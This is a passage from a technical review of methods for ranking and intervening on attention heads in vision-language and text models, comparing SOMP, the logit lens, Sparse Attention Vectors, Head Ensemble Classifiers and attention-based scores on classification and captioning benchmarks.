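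The traffic sign results are informative only at 8 heads, where accuracy fell to 0.01 with SOMP and 0.48 with the logit lens, because SOMP's accuracy can't fall much further with more heads. A score of 0.01 is below chance for 43 signs, which suggests invalid or consistently wrong answers, though a model that named the same rare sign every time could also score that low.

Basile and colleagues report only normalised accuracies, which makes it hard to judge how much accuracy the model lost. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B on traffic signs, a score of 0.48 would be a loss of 47 percentage points if the model originally classified 90% of the signs correctly, but only 10 points if it started at 20%. The averages in the table give both cases equal weight.

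### Layers, scores and inversion

The random sets match the layers of the SOMP heads, not those of the logit lens heads. The logit lens probably favours heads in late layers, so inverting them would affect fewer subsequent layers. Part of SOMP's advantage could therefore come from the layers it selects rather than the heads within them.

For digits, the choice of layers alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, because inverting random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Layers matter more on EuroSAT, where inverting 32 random heads from SOMP's layers lowered accuracy to 0.74, not far from the 0.66 for the logit lens heads. A fairer comparison would give the logit lens heads their own layer-matched controls and measure how much further each ranking lowers accuracy than its controls do.

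Explained variance differs from the average logit in how it treats signs, output length and overlap between class words. Basile and colleagues didn't test intermediate scores, such as the average squared logit or the average cosine. Their experiment therefore supports explained variance over this use of the logit lens, but it doesn't show which of the three differences matters.

All of these results also come from inverting the heads' outputs, which can cause errors even when the model would work without those heads. Zeroing the same heads would show how much of the damage comes from losing their output and how much from reversing it. It might also change which of the two rankings performs better, because inversion magnifies the effect of heads with long output vectors.

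### Three other models

Basile and colleagues repeated the SOMP and random conditions on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but did not run the logit lens on these models for classification. The experiments can therefore show whether SOMP finds influential heads in other models, but not whether it finds them better than the logit lens does.

The table gives the mean normalised accuracy, again calculated from the scores on the six datasets, with SOMP first and the random sets second. LLaVA-NeXT-13B has 1,600 heads (40 layers of 40), so 32 heads are a smaller share of the total than in the other models.

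| Model | 32 heads as a share | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.1% | 0.70 / 0.98 | 0.49 / 0.97 | 0.30 / 0.92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 2.0% | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.97 |
| Gemma3-12B | 4.2% | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.39 / 0.97 | 0.10 / 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.1% | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.34 / 0.91 | 0.20 / 0.72 |

Across all four models, inverting the SOMP heads did more damage than inverting the median random set in 69 of 72 conditions, and the three exceptions were all at 8 heads. On digits, the gap was especially large in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where inverting 32 selected heads reduced accuracy to 0.00 on MNIST and 0.01 on SVHN, while inverting random sets left it at 1.00 and 0.98.

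On other datasets, inverting 32 random heads lowered accuracy substantially. The median random set lowered it to 0.53 on textures and 0.38 on traffic signs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and to 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.41 on traffic signs in Gemma3-12B. Inverting the selected heads lowered accuracy more, but inverting any 32 heads in those layers would probably have caused some of that drop.

The models look more alike when compared at a similar share of heads. About 2% of the heads is 32 in LLaVA-NeXT-13B and 16 in Gemma3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At that share, the SOMP means are 0.29, 0.39 and 0.34, respectively, and the random means are 0.97, 0.97 and 0.91. Much of the extra damage from intervening on 32 random heads in Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may therefore arise because 32 is a larger share of their heads.

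The number of heads that must be inverted before accuracy collapses varies by model and dataset. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, inverting the first 8 heads selected for MNIST barely changed accuracy (0.97), but inverting the first 16 reduced it to 0.26. In Gemma3-12B, accuracy on DTD fell from 0.99 with 8 heads inverted to 0.23 with 16. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 43% of its accuracy on DTD with only 8 heads inverted. The weak effect of the first 16 texture heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B therefore does not hold for texture recognition in general.

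Accuracy can rise when more heads are inverted. Gemma3-12B's accuracy on MNIST was 0.01 with 16 heads inverted and 0.11 with 32. The model may have gone from giving invalid or consistently wrong answers to naming the same digit every time, which would raise accuracy without any recovery in its ability to recognise digits.

No independent replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. Maiorca presents the same results in his thesis, but he is one of the original researchers.

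### Shared heads and shared damage

A good ranking should select similar heads for similar tasks, and inverting the heads selected for one task should do less harm to unrelated tasks. Basile and colleagues tested both predictions on LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Converted to head counts, this overlap is 7 of 8, 13 of 16 and 27 of 32 for MNIST and SVHN, and 5 of 8, 9 of 16 and 15 of 32 for EuroSAT and RESISC45. MNIST and EuroSAT share no heads when 8 or 16 are selected, and 4 when 32 are. Two unrelated selections of 32 heads would share one on average.

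Some of this overlap follows from the method. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, so SOMP searches for heads using essentially the same words. EuroSAT and RESISC45 both include forests and rivers, and many traffic sign names contain numbers. Similar word lists would produce similar rankings even if the model used different heads to recognise the images. The accuracy results are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

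Each row of the next table shows what happened when Basile and colleagues inverted the 32 heads selected for one dataset and tested the model on all six.

| Heads selected for | MNIST | SVHN | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | DTD | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| SVHN | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| EuroSAT | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
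| RESISC45 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| DTD | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GTSRB | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Intervening on heads selected for either digit dataset reduced accuracy on both to nearly zero, but left it at 0.92 or more on RESISC45. Intervening on heads selected for aerial views greatly reduced accuracy on EuroSAT, but had little or no effect on digits. This is good evidence that the rankings find heads with some specialisation, and stronger evidence than a comparison with random heads alone would provide.

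The results for traffic signs are harder to interpret. Basile and colleagues found that heads selected for digits also reduced accuracy on GTSRB, and suggested that some heads recognise numbers in both settings. The results at 8 heads fit this explanation well. The MNIST and SVHN selections lowered traffic sign accuracy to 0.58 and 0.63, while the selections for the other three datasets left it between 0.79 and 0.91.

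At 32 heads, however, inverting the heads selected for RESISC45 lowered traffic sign accuracy to 0.17, about as much as inverting those for SVHN and more than inverting those for MNIST, although aerial photographs have no obvious connection with numbers. Traffic sign classification may be fragile, perhaps because the names are long and the model has to reproduce them exactly. Better evidence for the number explanation is that inverting heads selected for traffic signs harmed digit recognition more than texture or aerial view recognition.

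Inverting the heads selected on a dataset doesn't always lower accuracy on that dataset the most. With 16 heads inverted, the SVHN selection lowered MNIST accuracy to 0.12, while MNIST's own selection lowered it only to 0.28. The two selections differ by three heads. At 8 heads they differ by one, and the MNIST selection lowered accuracy more on both datasets. Swapping that one head, which ranked near the cut-off, changed MNIST accuracy from 0.69 to 0.84, so small differences between rankings can matter a great deal when only 8 heads are inverted.

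Inverting the shared heads and the remaining heads separately would show which group causes the losses. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) made a comparable split among attention-selected heads that Qwen3-VL-8B uses in other visual tasks. None of the 12 sets unique to one setting had a detectable effect beyond that of 20 layer-matched random sets. Equally small subsets of the shared heads, where tested, had no detectable effect either. Comparisons of shared and unique heads therefore need sets of the same size.

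The keyword version of SOMP could help separate shared vocabulary from shared function, because its word lists come from descriptions of the images rather than from class names. Basile and colleagues describe its results as analogous to those with class names, but show them only in a bar chart for 16 and 32 heads, without a logit lens baseline or a transfer test. It is therefore hard to tell how much class names improve the ranking, or whether SOMP would still beat the logit lens without them.

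### Countries, colours and quantities

Basile and colleagues also looked for specific effects in text, using Mistral-7B and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions in which country names make up just over 6% of the test answers. They selected heads for country names on the training questions, inverted up to 32 of them and measured F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

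With 8 or more SOMP heads inverted, the model became noticeably worse at questions about countries, while its score on other questions fell more gradually. Inverting the logit lens heads harmed both groups about equally. Some effect on the other questions is expected because many of them also involve places. Basile and colleagues wrote that random heads had no significant impact, while Maiorca's thesis describes the impact as limited.

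Image captions provide clearer evidence. Basile and colleagues selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B for words about colour, sentiment and quantity. They then inverted those heads and counted how often the words appeared in captions for Flickr30k photographs. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people. Values in the table are relative to the untouched model.

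| Words | Heads | SOMP: word count | SOMP: quality | Logit lens: word count | Logit lens: quality | Random: word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| Colour | 16 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Colour | 32 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment | 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Sentiment | 16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
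| Sentiment | 32 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Quantity | 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Quantity | 16 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Quantity | 32 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

The choice of ranking matters more in captioning than in classification. Inverting 32 heads for colour words lowered caption quality by about a fifth with either ranking, but it removed 86% of the colour words with the SOMP ranking and only 46% with the logit lens. Inverting the logit lens heads never reduced the number of sentiment or quantity words.

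The sentiment figures are probably based on very few words. The published ratios are all consistent with about 30 sentiment words across all the original captions. If so, inverting 8 SOMP heads left about 3 of them, while inverting 8 logit lens heads raised the number to about 37. That is still a clear difference, but the highest random result, 1.32, would reflect about ten extra words.

The edits can change words outside the word list. When Basile and colleagues inverted 16 heads for quantity, "Two women walking dogs on leashes" became "Woman walking dog on leash", losing the plurals as well as the number. When they instead multiplied the same heads' outputs by five, the caption described three people and two dogs. The heads influenced the quantities in the captions, but strengthening them didn't make the model count correctly.

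Amplifying heads also gave different results for the two rankings. Multiplying 32 SOMP heads by five made colour words 2.4 times as frequent, sentiment words 4.6 times and quantity words 1.6 times, while quality stayed at 0.88 or above. Amplifying 32 logit lens heads for quantity reduced quantity words to 0.33 times their original frequency and quality to 0.54.

In other models, larger edits could ruin the captions. In Gemma3-12B, inverting 32 random heads from the same layers as the colour heads reduced quality to 0.25 and the number of colour words to 0.27. Inverting the colour heads themselves left quality at 0.68 and colour words at 1.06. A low count of colour words is therefore not enough to show that heads are specific to colour. Basile and colleagues report only settings in which the SOMP heads kept quality above 0.5, so the results for these models leave out some of the failures.

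SOMP's advantage over the logit lens varied by concept and was smaller for toxic language in Mistral-7B. Inverting 32 heads chosen with the logit lens reduced toxic words that were not used to select the heads to 0.78 and 0.59 of their original frequency on the two sets of prompts. With heads chosen by SOMP, the figures were 0.72 and 0.56.

### Recognising a class and writing its name

When the model's caption describes a dachshund "wearing a sweater" but no longer calls the sweater pink, the model may have lost the colour information, or it may only have stopped writing colour words. The classification results have the same ambiguity, because exact-match accuracy doesn't distinguish lost information from a change in wording.

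In the transfer results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, each selection of 32 heads left accuracy at 0.86 or higher on at least one other dataset, so none of them destroyed the model's general ability to answer with a name from the list. Basile and colleagues report no such test for the other models. Gemma3-12B scored 0.00 on RESISC45, DTD and GTSRB with 32 selected heads inverted, and may have stopped giving valid answers altogether.

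Even in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the heads selected for digits could affect only the writing of digits. Explained variance selects heads that write class words, and inverting those heads pushes the model away from those words. Exact-match accuracy should therefore drop whether or not the heads help to recognise the image.

Changing the answer format would help distinguish these possibilities. The prompt could assign an arbitrary letter to each digit and ask for the letter, so the model never has to write the digit. If accuracy stayed high after inversion, the heads would mainly affect the wording of the answer. If accuracy fell just as far as before, the heads would probably carry information the model needs to classify the image, although the model might still rely on the digit's name internally to find the letter. A second check would be to ask the model to copy a digit from text, with no image.

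## Ranking heads by how well their outputs separate the classes

The explained-variance score misses heads that write class information in directions no class word matches, like the imaginary head that tells threes from eights in a third coordinate. Labelled images can reveal such heads without a word list. A head ranks highly if a simple classifier can sort the images by class using only that head's vectors. Two published methods rank heads this way and then combine the best ones into a classifier that replaces the model's own answer.

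### Sparse Attention Vectors

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, introduced a method called Sparse Attention Vectors. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and typically uses 20 labelled examples per class:

1. Run the model on each image with a question, and record every head's attention vector at the last token.
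2. For each head, average the vectors of each class. The average is the class's centroid.
3. Assign each image to the class whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector.
4. Count how many images each head assigns correctly, and keep the 20 heads with the highest counts.
5. For a new image, let each of the 20 heads vote for the class with the most similar centroid. The class with the most votes wins.

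If $a_h(x)$ is the attention vector of head *h* for image *x*, and class *c* has *K* labelled images, the centroid and the score are

$$\mu_{h,c} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} a_h(x_i), \qquad S_h = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_c \cos\bigl(a_h(x_i), \mu_{h,c}\bigr) = y_i\Bigr]$$

Each head is scored on the same images that define its centroids, so each image pulls the centroid of its own class towards itself. With one image per class, every image would be its own centroid and practically every head would score 100%. The effect is much smaller with 20 images per class, because each image supplies only a twentieth of its centroid.

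Mitra and colleagues read the vectors at the last token because that position can attend to the whole input. They tested this choice with LLaVA-OneVision-7B on EuroSAT, where the model chose among four types of land. Vectors from the last token gave 86.7% accuracy, compared with 82.7% from a token in the middle of the input and 24.9% from the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same for every image and accuracy is no better than chance.

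On a test of whether a statement about a picture is false, the middle token scored 49.8% and the last token scored 80.8%. The middle token probably comes before the statement, in which case its vectors can't reflect what the statement says.

### What 20 heads can do

Twenty heads are 2.6% of the 784 in Qwen2-VL-7B. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using more than twenty improved accuracy only slightly. The table gives accuracy in percent for five image datasets. Each question had 16 options for ImageNet and four for the other datasets. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, here on the same labelled examples.

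| Dataset | LLaVA-OneVision: own answer | LoRA | 20 heads | Qwen2-VL: own answer | LoRA | 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 66.5 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 54.7 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Pets | 88.1 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| ImageNet | 92.5 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 84.4 | 96.4 | 97.6 |
| Flowers | 83.2 | 91.2 | 99.6 | 93.7 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Birds | 85.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 98.7 |

The selected heads outperformed the model's own answers in every case, but the model had no labelled examples to learn from. LoRA is the fairer comparison, and the heads outperformed it in nine of ten cases, sometimes narrowly.

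The decoder may not be necessary for this result. Mitra and colleagues also computed class centroids from SigLIP, a CLIP-like model with no decoder, and reached 88.2% on EuroSAT, slightly more than the 86.7% from LLaVA-OneVision's heads. The heads did clearly better when the question combined an image with text. In the test with false statements, joining SigLIP's image and text vectors gave only 48.6%.

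The ranking tolerates some wrong labels. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 86.0% when five of the 20 examples per class were replaced by wrong ones, and 79.0% when ten were. In the test with false statements, ten wrong examples per class lowered accuracy to 50.3%. That task has only two classes, so if half of the examples in each belong to the other, the two centroids should be nearly the same.

Mitra and colleagues also report that the heads generalise to similar tasks, but the evidence is weak for transfer from harmful requests to false statements. Heads selected on a dataset of harmful requests scored 55.3% at detecting false statements. That is better than the model's own 34.7% but far below the 80.8% from heads selected for the task, and guessing between two equally common answers would give 50%.

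### A Gaussian score for few examples

Head Ensemble Classifiers, the method of de Senneville and colleagues, needs only four labelled images per class. It scales each attention vector to length 1 and assumes that a head's vectors for one class follow a Gaussian distribution. Each class has its own mean $\mu_{h,c}$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma_h$, which describes how far the vectors spread in each direction. The logit of class *c* is then

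$$\ell_{h,c}(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(a_h(x) - \mu_{h,c}\bigr)^\top\, \Sigma_h^{-1}\, \bigl(a_h(x) - \mu_{h,c}\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

This is a squared distance to the class mean that gives less weight to directions in which images of every class vary a lot. Suppose a head's vectors have two coordinates, with variance 9 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The mean is (1, 1) for forests and (−1, −1) for rivers, and a forest image produces (−2, 0.8). For simplicity, the example omits the scaling to length 1.

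The image is closer to the river mean (4.24) than to the forest mean (9.04) by ordinary squared distance, and its cosine similarity to the river mean is also higher. Dividing each squared difference by the variance changes the distances to about 13.1 for rivers and 1.2 for forests, which correctly classifies the image as forest. The first coordinate varies so much within each class that a difference of 3 there means little.

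With ten classes and four images each, there are only 40 vectors to estimate a covariance matrix with 128 rows and columns. The estimated matrix has no inverse because 40 vectors can't vary in all 128 directions. De Senneville and colleagues therefore estimate the inverse with an adjustment:

$$\hat{\Sigma}_h^{-1} = D\,\Bigl((n-1)\,\hat{\Sigma}_h + \text{tr}(\hat{\Sigma}_h)\, I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Here *D* is 128, *n* is the number of images, and $\hat{\Sigma}_h$ on the right is the ordinary estimate. The second term adds the same amount of variance in every direction, which makes the matrix invertible. Sharing one matrix among the classes also helps, because four images give almost no information about how a single class varies.

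A Gaussian model fitted to so few images often classifies all of them correctly. Many heads then tie at 100%, and accuracy can't show which are best. The score is therefore the average probability that the head gives to the correct class:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{h,y_i}(x_i), \qquad p_{h,c}(x) = \frac{\exp(\ell_{h,c}(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_{h,j}(x)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how quickly the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 40 on every image in one head and by 5 on every image in another. Both heads have an accuracy of 100%. At τ = 1, their scores are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.99. At τ = 10, the value de Senneville and colleagues use, the scores are 0.98 and 0.62. As τ approaches zero, the score becomes ordinary accuracy.

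For a new image, the method averages the class probabilities from the 20 highest-ranked heads. A majority vote worked almost as well. De Senneville and colleagues tried eight ways to combine the heads, and all scored between 93.9% and 94.0% on ten-way tasks.

### Few-shot results

The main test used 12 datasets, with four labelled images per class and no class names. Prompts asked about the dataset's subject, such as a bird's species. With Qwen2-VL, Head Ensemble Classifiers averaged 82.4% accuracy, and Sparse Attention Vectors averaged 80.0% with the same images. A linear classifier trained on the model's final vector at the last token averaged 79.9%, so selecting heads gave Sparse Attention Vectors almost no advantage in this test.

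Changing the prompt improved accuracy more than using the selected heads did. When the question asked what object was in the image, the linear classifier on the final vector scored 75.6%. Asking about the subject of the dataset added 4.3 points, and replacing the final vector with the 20 selected heads added another 2.5. For aircraft models, the more specific question raised accuracy from 40.9% to 60.7%.

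These averages are more reliable than the finding that about a quarter of Qwen2-VL's 784 heads classify images better than the final vector. The small tasks behind that finding each had only 50 test images, so a single head's score has a standard error of about four points at 90% accuracy.

The final vector also has 3,584 numbers, 28 times as many as an attention vector, which may make it harder to fit a classifier to 40 images. So a head that outperforms the final vector doesn't necessarily contain information that the final vector lacks.

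### Ranking text-heads separately

De Senneville and colleagues use the term "vision-heads" for the heads selected from labelled images. They also select a second set, "text-heads", to classify images by class name, as CLIP does. To represent a class such as "beagle", they replace the image with the sentence "You are given an image of a beagle", keep the rest of the prompt, and record each head's attention vector at the last token. The logit of a class is the dot product of this vector and the same head's vector for the image.

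A text-head therefore has to produce similar vectors for a picture of a beagle and a sentence that mentions one, whereas a vision-head only has to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same class. A head that does this very well for pictures can still be useless as a text-head.

A text-head's score is again the average probability of the correct class over labelled images. A true zero-shot task provides only the class names, without labelled images. De Senneville and colleagues therefore chose 20 text-heads using 100 random ImageNet tasks and used the same 20 on every dataset.

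The table gives percent accuracy on ten-way tasks, with the class names listed in the prompt. The models' own answers come from a multiple-choice prompt. DFN and SigLIP are the CLIP-type models that supplied the vision encoders of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision.

| Dataset | Qwen2-VL: own answer | Qwen2-VL: text-heads | DFN | LLaVA-OneVision: own answer | LLaVA-OneVision: text-heads | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
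| Pets | 84.1 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 97.0 |
| EuroSAT | 33.6 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Actions (UCF101) | 85.6 | 92.6 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 87.1 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 94.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 98.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Textures (DTD) | 70.9 | 84.2 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| Aircraft | 62.1 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 61.9 | 73.0 | 79.6 |
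| Food | 91.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 97.1 |
| Flowers | 78.3 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 95.8 |
| Cars | 91.1 | 97.7 | 99.6 | 92.5 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| Birds | 69.7 | 85.9 | 96.5 | 63.7 | 67.2 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs | 54.5 | 63.8 | 45.3 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 47.1 |
| Average | 76.1 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 85.0 |

The text-heads raised Qwen2-VL's average from 76.1% to 86.2% and improved on the model's own answers for every dataset. LLaVA-OneVision gained only 2.4 points.

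CLIP models still score higher on many datasets. De Senneville and colleagues count seven of 12 for DFN and eight of 12 for SigLIP, although DFN's lead on Caltech101 is a tie to one decimal place. The text-heads trail furthest on birds, where Qwen2-VL's are 10.6 points behind DFN and LLaVA-OneVision's are 28.3 behind SigLIP. Qwen2-VL's text-heads beat DFN on the other five datasets, which are the only ones where DFN scores below 90%. Their average lead of 1.5 points over DFN comes entirely from traffic signs; without that dataset, both average 88.3%.

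The comparison also favours the generative models in encoder size. De Senneville and colleagues tested the separate CLIP models in the Base size, which has 12 layers, while Qwen2-VL's vision encoder has 32. A larger CLIP model might outperform the generative models by more.

Ten-way tasks are also easier than choosing among all the classes in a dataset. When every class was a candidate and the prompt didn't list them, Qwen2-VL's text-heads averaged 64.5%, below DFN's 69.2%. Combining text-heads and vision-heads gave 83.0%, compared with 81.5% for the best method based on DFN. CLIP-based methods still scored higher on the EuroSAT, Caltech101, food, cars and birds datasets.

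Text-heads chosen on one dataset seem to work for many kinds of image. Those chosen on ImageNet averaged 88.5% accuracy across ten datasets, the same as text-heads chosen separately for each dataset. Vision-heads averaged 93.8% when chosen on ImageNet and 94.2% when chosen on each dataset. The rankings by explained variance looked more specialised, since the top 16 heads for handwritten digits and the top 16 for EuroSAT had none in common. But those rankings come from another model, and similar accuracies don't show that the ImageNet set contains the same heads as the others. Because so many heads carry class information, two different sets of 20 may work equally well.

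### Readable information and used information

A high separability score shows that a classifier can recover the class from a head's output vectors, but it does not show that the model uses that information to produce its answer. Deleting every layer after the head would leave its score unchanged, even though the model could no longer answer.

Researchers who study text models have debated this problem for years. They train small classifiers, known as probes, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard argument that a probe can be accurate even if the network ignores the property. Researchers train the network on its own task and freeze it before training the probe, so the probe's accuracy depends on the network's vectors and the labels, but not on the network's output. *What do your logits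 know?* (2026) treats this distinction between available and causally used information as well established.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that unused information can be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this problem with an experiment that makes a property useless for the task. For example, knowing the tense can't help a model judge whether one sentence follows from another if all its training sentences have the same tense. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict such properties. This may be partly because the information was already in the pretrained word vectors given to the model.

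In a vision-language model, the image tokens already contain a lot of class information when they enter the decoder, so a head that attends to them for any reason may copy some of it. Belinkov notes that probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. Replacing a head's value matrix with a random one and measuring how well the head still separates the classes would show how much of its score comes simply from attending to the image.

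Both methods also discard the length of the attention vector and skip the output projection, so a head that barely affects the residual stream can rank first.

Probes sometimes find information that a network uses, but a probe's accuracy alone can't settle whether the network uses a property. Belinkov describes two experiments on language models with opposite outcomes. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to predict whether a subject is singular or plural, then adjusted the network's vectors in the direction that improved the probe's prediction. The language model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained linear probes for a property and removed the directions they found. Removing a property that probes could predict well did not necessarily do much harm to the language model.

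For someone who only wants a classifier, a head is useful if its output classifies new images accurately, whether or not the model itself would have used that output. Both groups measure this accuracy directly. Belinkov also accepts this use of probes, as a guide to what someone can extract from a representation for another task.

The reply doesn't support claims about how the model classifies images. Mitra and colleagues motivate their method by pointing to brain areas that specialise in certain tasks, and they describe the selected heads as interpretable because they show where the informative features are. The heads do show where a classifier can find those features, but calling them the model's classification heads would require evidence that the model depends on them.

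The success of both methods suggests that models don't use all the information that can be read from their heads. Qwen2-VL answered 54.7% of Mitra and colleagues' EuroSAT questions correctly, while a classifier using the outputs of 20 of its heads reached 79.9%. Part of this gap may arise because the labelled images also teach the classifier what names such as "annual crop" and "permanent crop" mean in the dataset. The zero-shot results mostly avoid this problem, because the text-heads beat the model's own answer on datasets from which they had no labelled images.

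### The missing ablation

Neither group disabled its selected heads in the model. Both papers report ablations, but these vary parts of the method, such as the number of examples, the temperature or the prompt. They show what makes the classifier accurate, but not whether the model needs the heads.

The missing test would apply mean replacement to the 20 vision-heads at the last token, where both methods read them, and let the model answer as usual. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* calls for many layer-matched random sets, a measurement that doesn't vary from run to run, and a contrast that cancels the intervention's side effects.

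If disabling the heads that separate the classes best reduced accuracy much more than disabling random sets, that would indicate that the model depends on at least some of them. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the heads might be irrelevant to the answer, or some of the roughly 175 other heads that classify better than the final vector might supply the same information. Disabling larger sets in order of rank would help distinguish these explanations.

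Jiang and colleagues came closest to this test by masking the 10% of heads whose outputs best revealed which function a question required. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of high-level vision questions, such as object recognition, whose answers an automatic check still accepted. The last two give accuracy before and after the same kind of masking on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge.

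| Model | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.1 | 16.7 | 54 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.5 | 73.8 | 55 | 55 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.8 | 76.6 | 46 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.3 | 66.0 | 51 | 53 |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 67.6 | 63.5 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 38.7 | 21.2 | 20 | 21 |

Masking the selected heads reduced performance more than masking random heads in all six models, by margins of 4 to 69 points. Jiang and colleagues report a significant drop across all models on OK-VQA, but only Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost more than three points, and two models improved slightly. They did not mask random heads for comparison on that dataset, and they used at most 200 questions.

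Their probes also distinguished kinds of question, such as arithmetic from object recognition, whereas the vision-heads distinguish classes of image. Heads that reveal the kind of question might matter because they help the model work out what to do. When Park, Yu and colleagues instead ranked heads by information about the image, zeroing the heads that ranked high only on that list did little more harm than zeroing random heads.

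## Ranking heads by attention to the image or by measured effect

A classifier can often recover the class from a head that the model barely uses. Attention scores and effect scores are meant to reflect more closely what the model does. An attention score measures how strongly a head attends to the relevant part of the image while the model processes a question. An effect score measures the result of an intervention, such as how the answer changes when groups of heads are disabled.

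### Scores based on attention

Attention scores require images in which researchers know where the target is. For each example *x*, let $R_x$ be the image tokens that cover the target, and $Q_x$ the positions from which the researchers read a head's attention. At position *p*, head *h* pays the target an amount of attention $m^h_p$, the sum of its attention weights on those tokens:

$$m^h_p(x) = \sum_{j \in R_x} A^h_{p,j}(x), \qquad S_h = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\;\, \underset{p \in Q_x}{\text{mean}}\;\, m^h_p(x)$$

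The score $S_h$ averages this amount over the chosen positions and then over all examples. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the target from one question token and 0.5 from another, its score for that image is 0.4.

The published methods differ mainly in the question they ask the model and the token positions from which they read attention. *Gaze Heads* asks what is happening in a particular panel of a comic strip and reads attention from the last token of the prompt. Park, Choi and colleagues have the model find a described object. They read attention from the tokens of the question or of the generated answer, and call their highest-ranked heads visual retrieval heads. Neither method needs class names or a trained classifier.

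### Twelve versions of one score

These choices matter a great deal. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag computed 12 versions of the attention score for Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model strips of six comic panels or six photographs from the COCO dataset. The question either gave the target's position ("the N-th panel from the left") or described it ("Find the truck."). They read attention from the last token of the prompt, the question's tokens or the answer's tokens. For each of the 12 combinations, they selected the 100 highest-ranked heads out of 1,152.

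Changing only the positions from which attention was read left a median of 49 of the 100 selected heads in place. Changing the type of question left 55, and changing the pictures left 84. Unrelated selections would share about nine heads. Selections from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99, so sampling noise can't explain these differences.

The last token accounts for most of the disagreement. Selections based on the question's tokens and on the answer's tokens shared 70 to 79 heads when the question described the target. Selections based on the last token shared only 36 to 51 with either. The type of question also affected which heads were selected far more at the last token, where the selections for the two types shared 35 to 37 heads, than at the question's tokens, where they shared 73 to 79.

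### What the model loses without these heads

Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model needs the selected heads to classify images. They blocked all 100 heads from attending to image tokens and gave the model 400 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet photographs, each with four possible classes. Instead of checking a written answer, they measured the probability *P* of the correct letter, relative to the other three. They did this once with a photograph of the correct class and once with a photograph of a class that was not among the options:

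$$\text{net loss} = \left( P_{\text{match}} - P_{\text{match}}^{\text{blocked}} \right) - \left( P_{\text{mismatch}} - P_{\text{mismatch}}^{\text{blocked}} \right)$$

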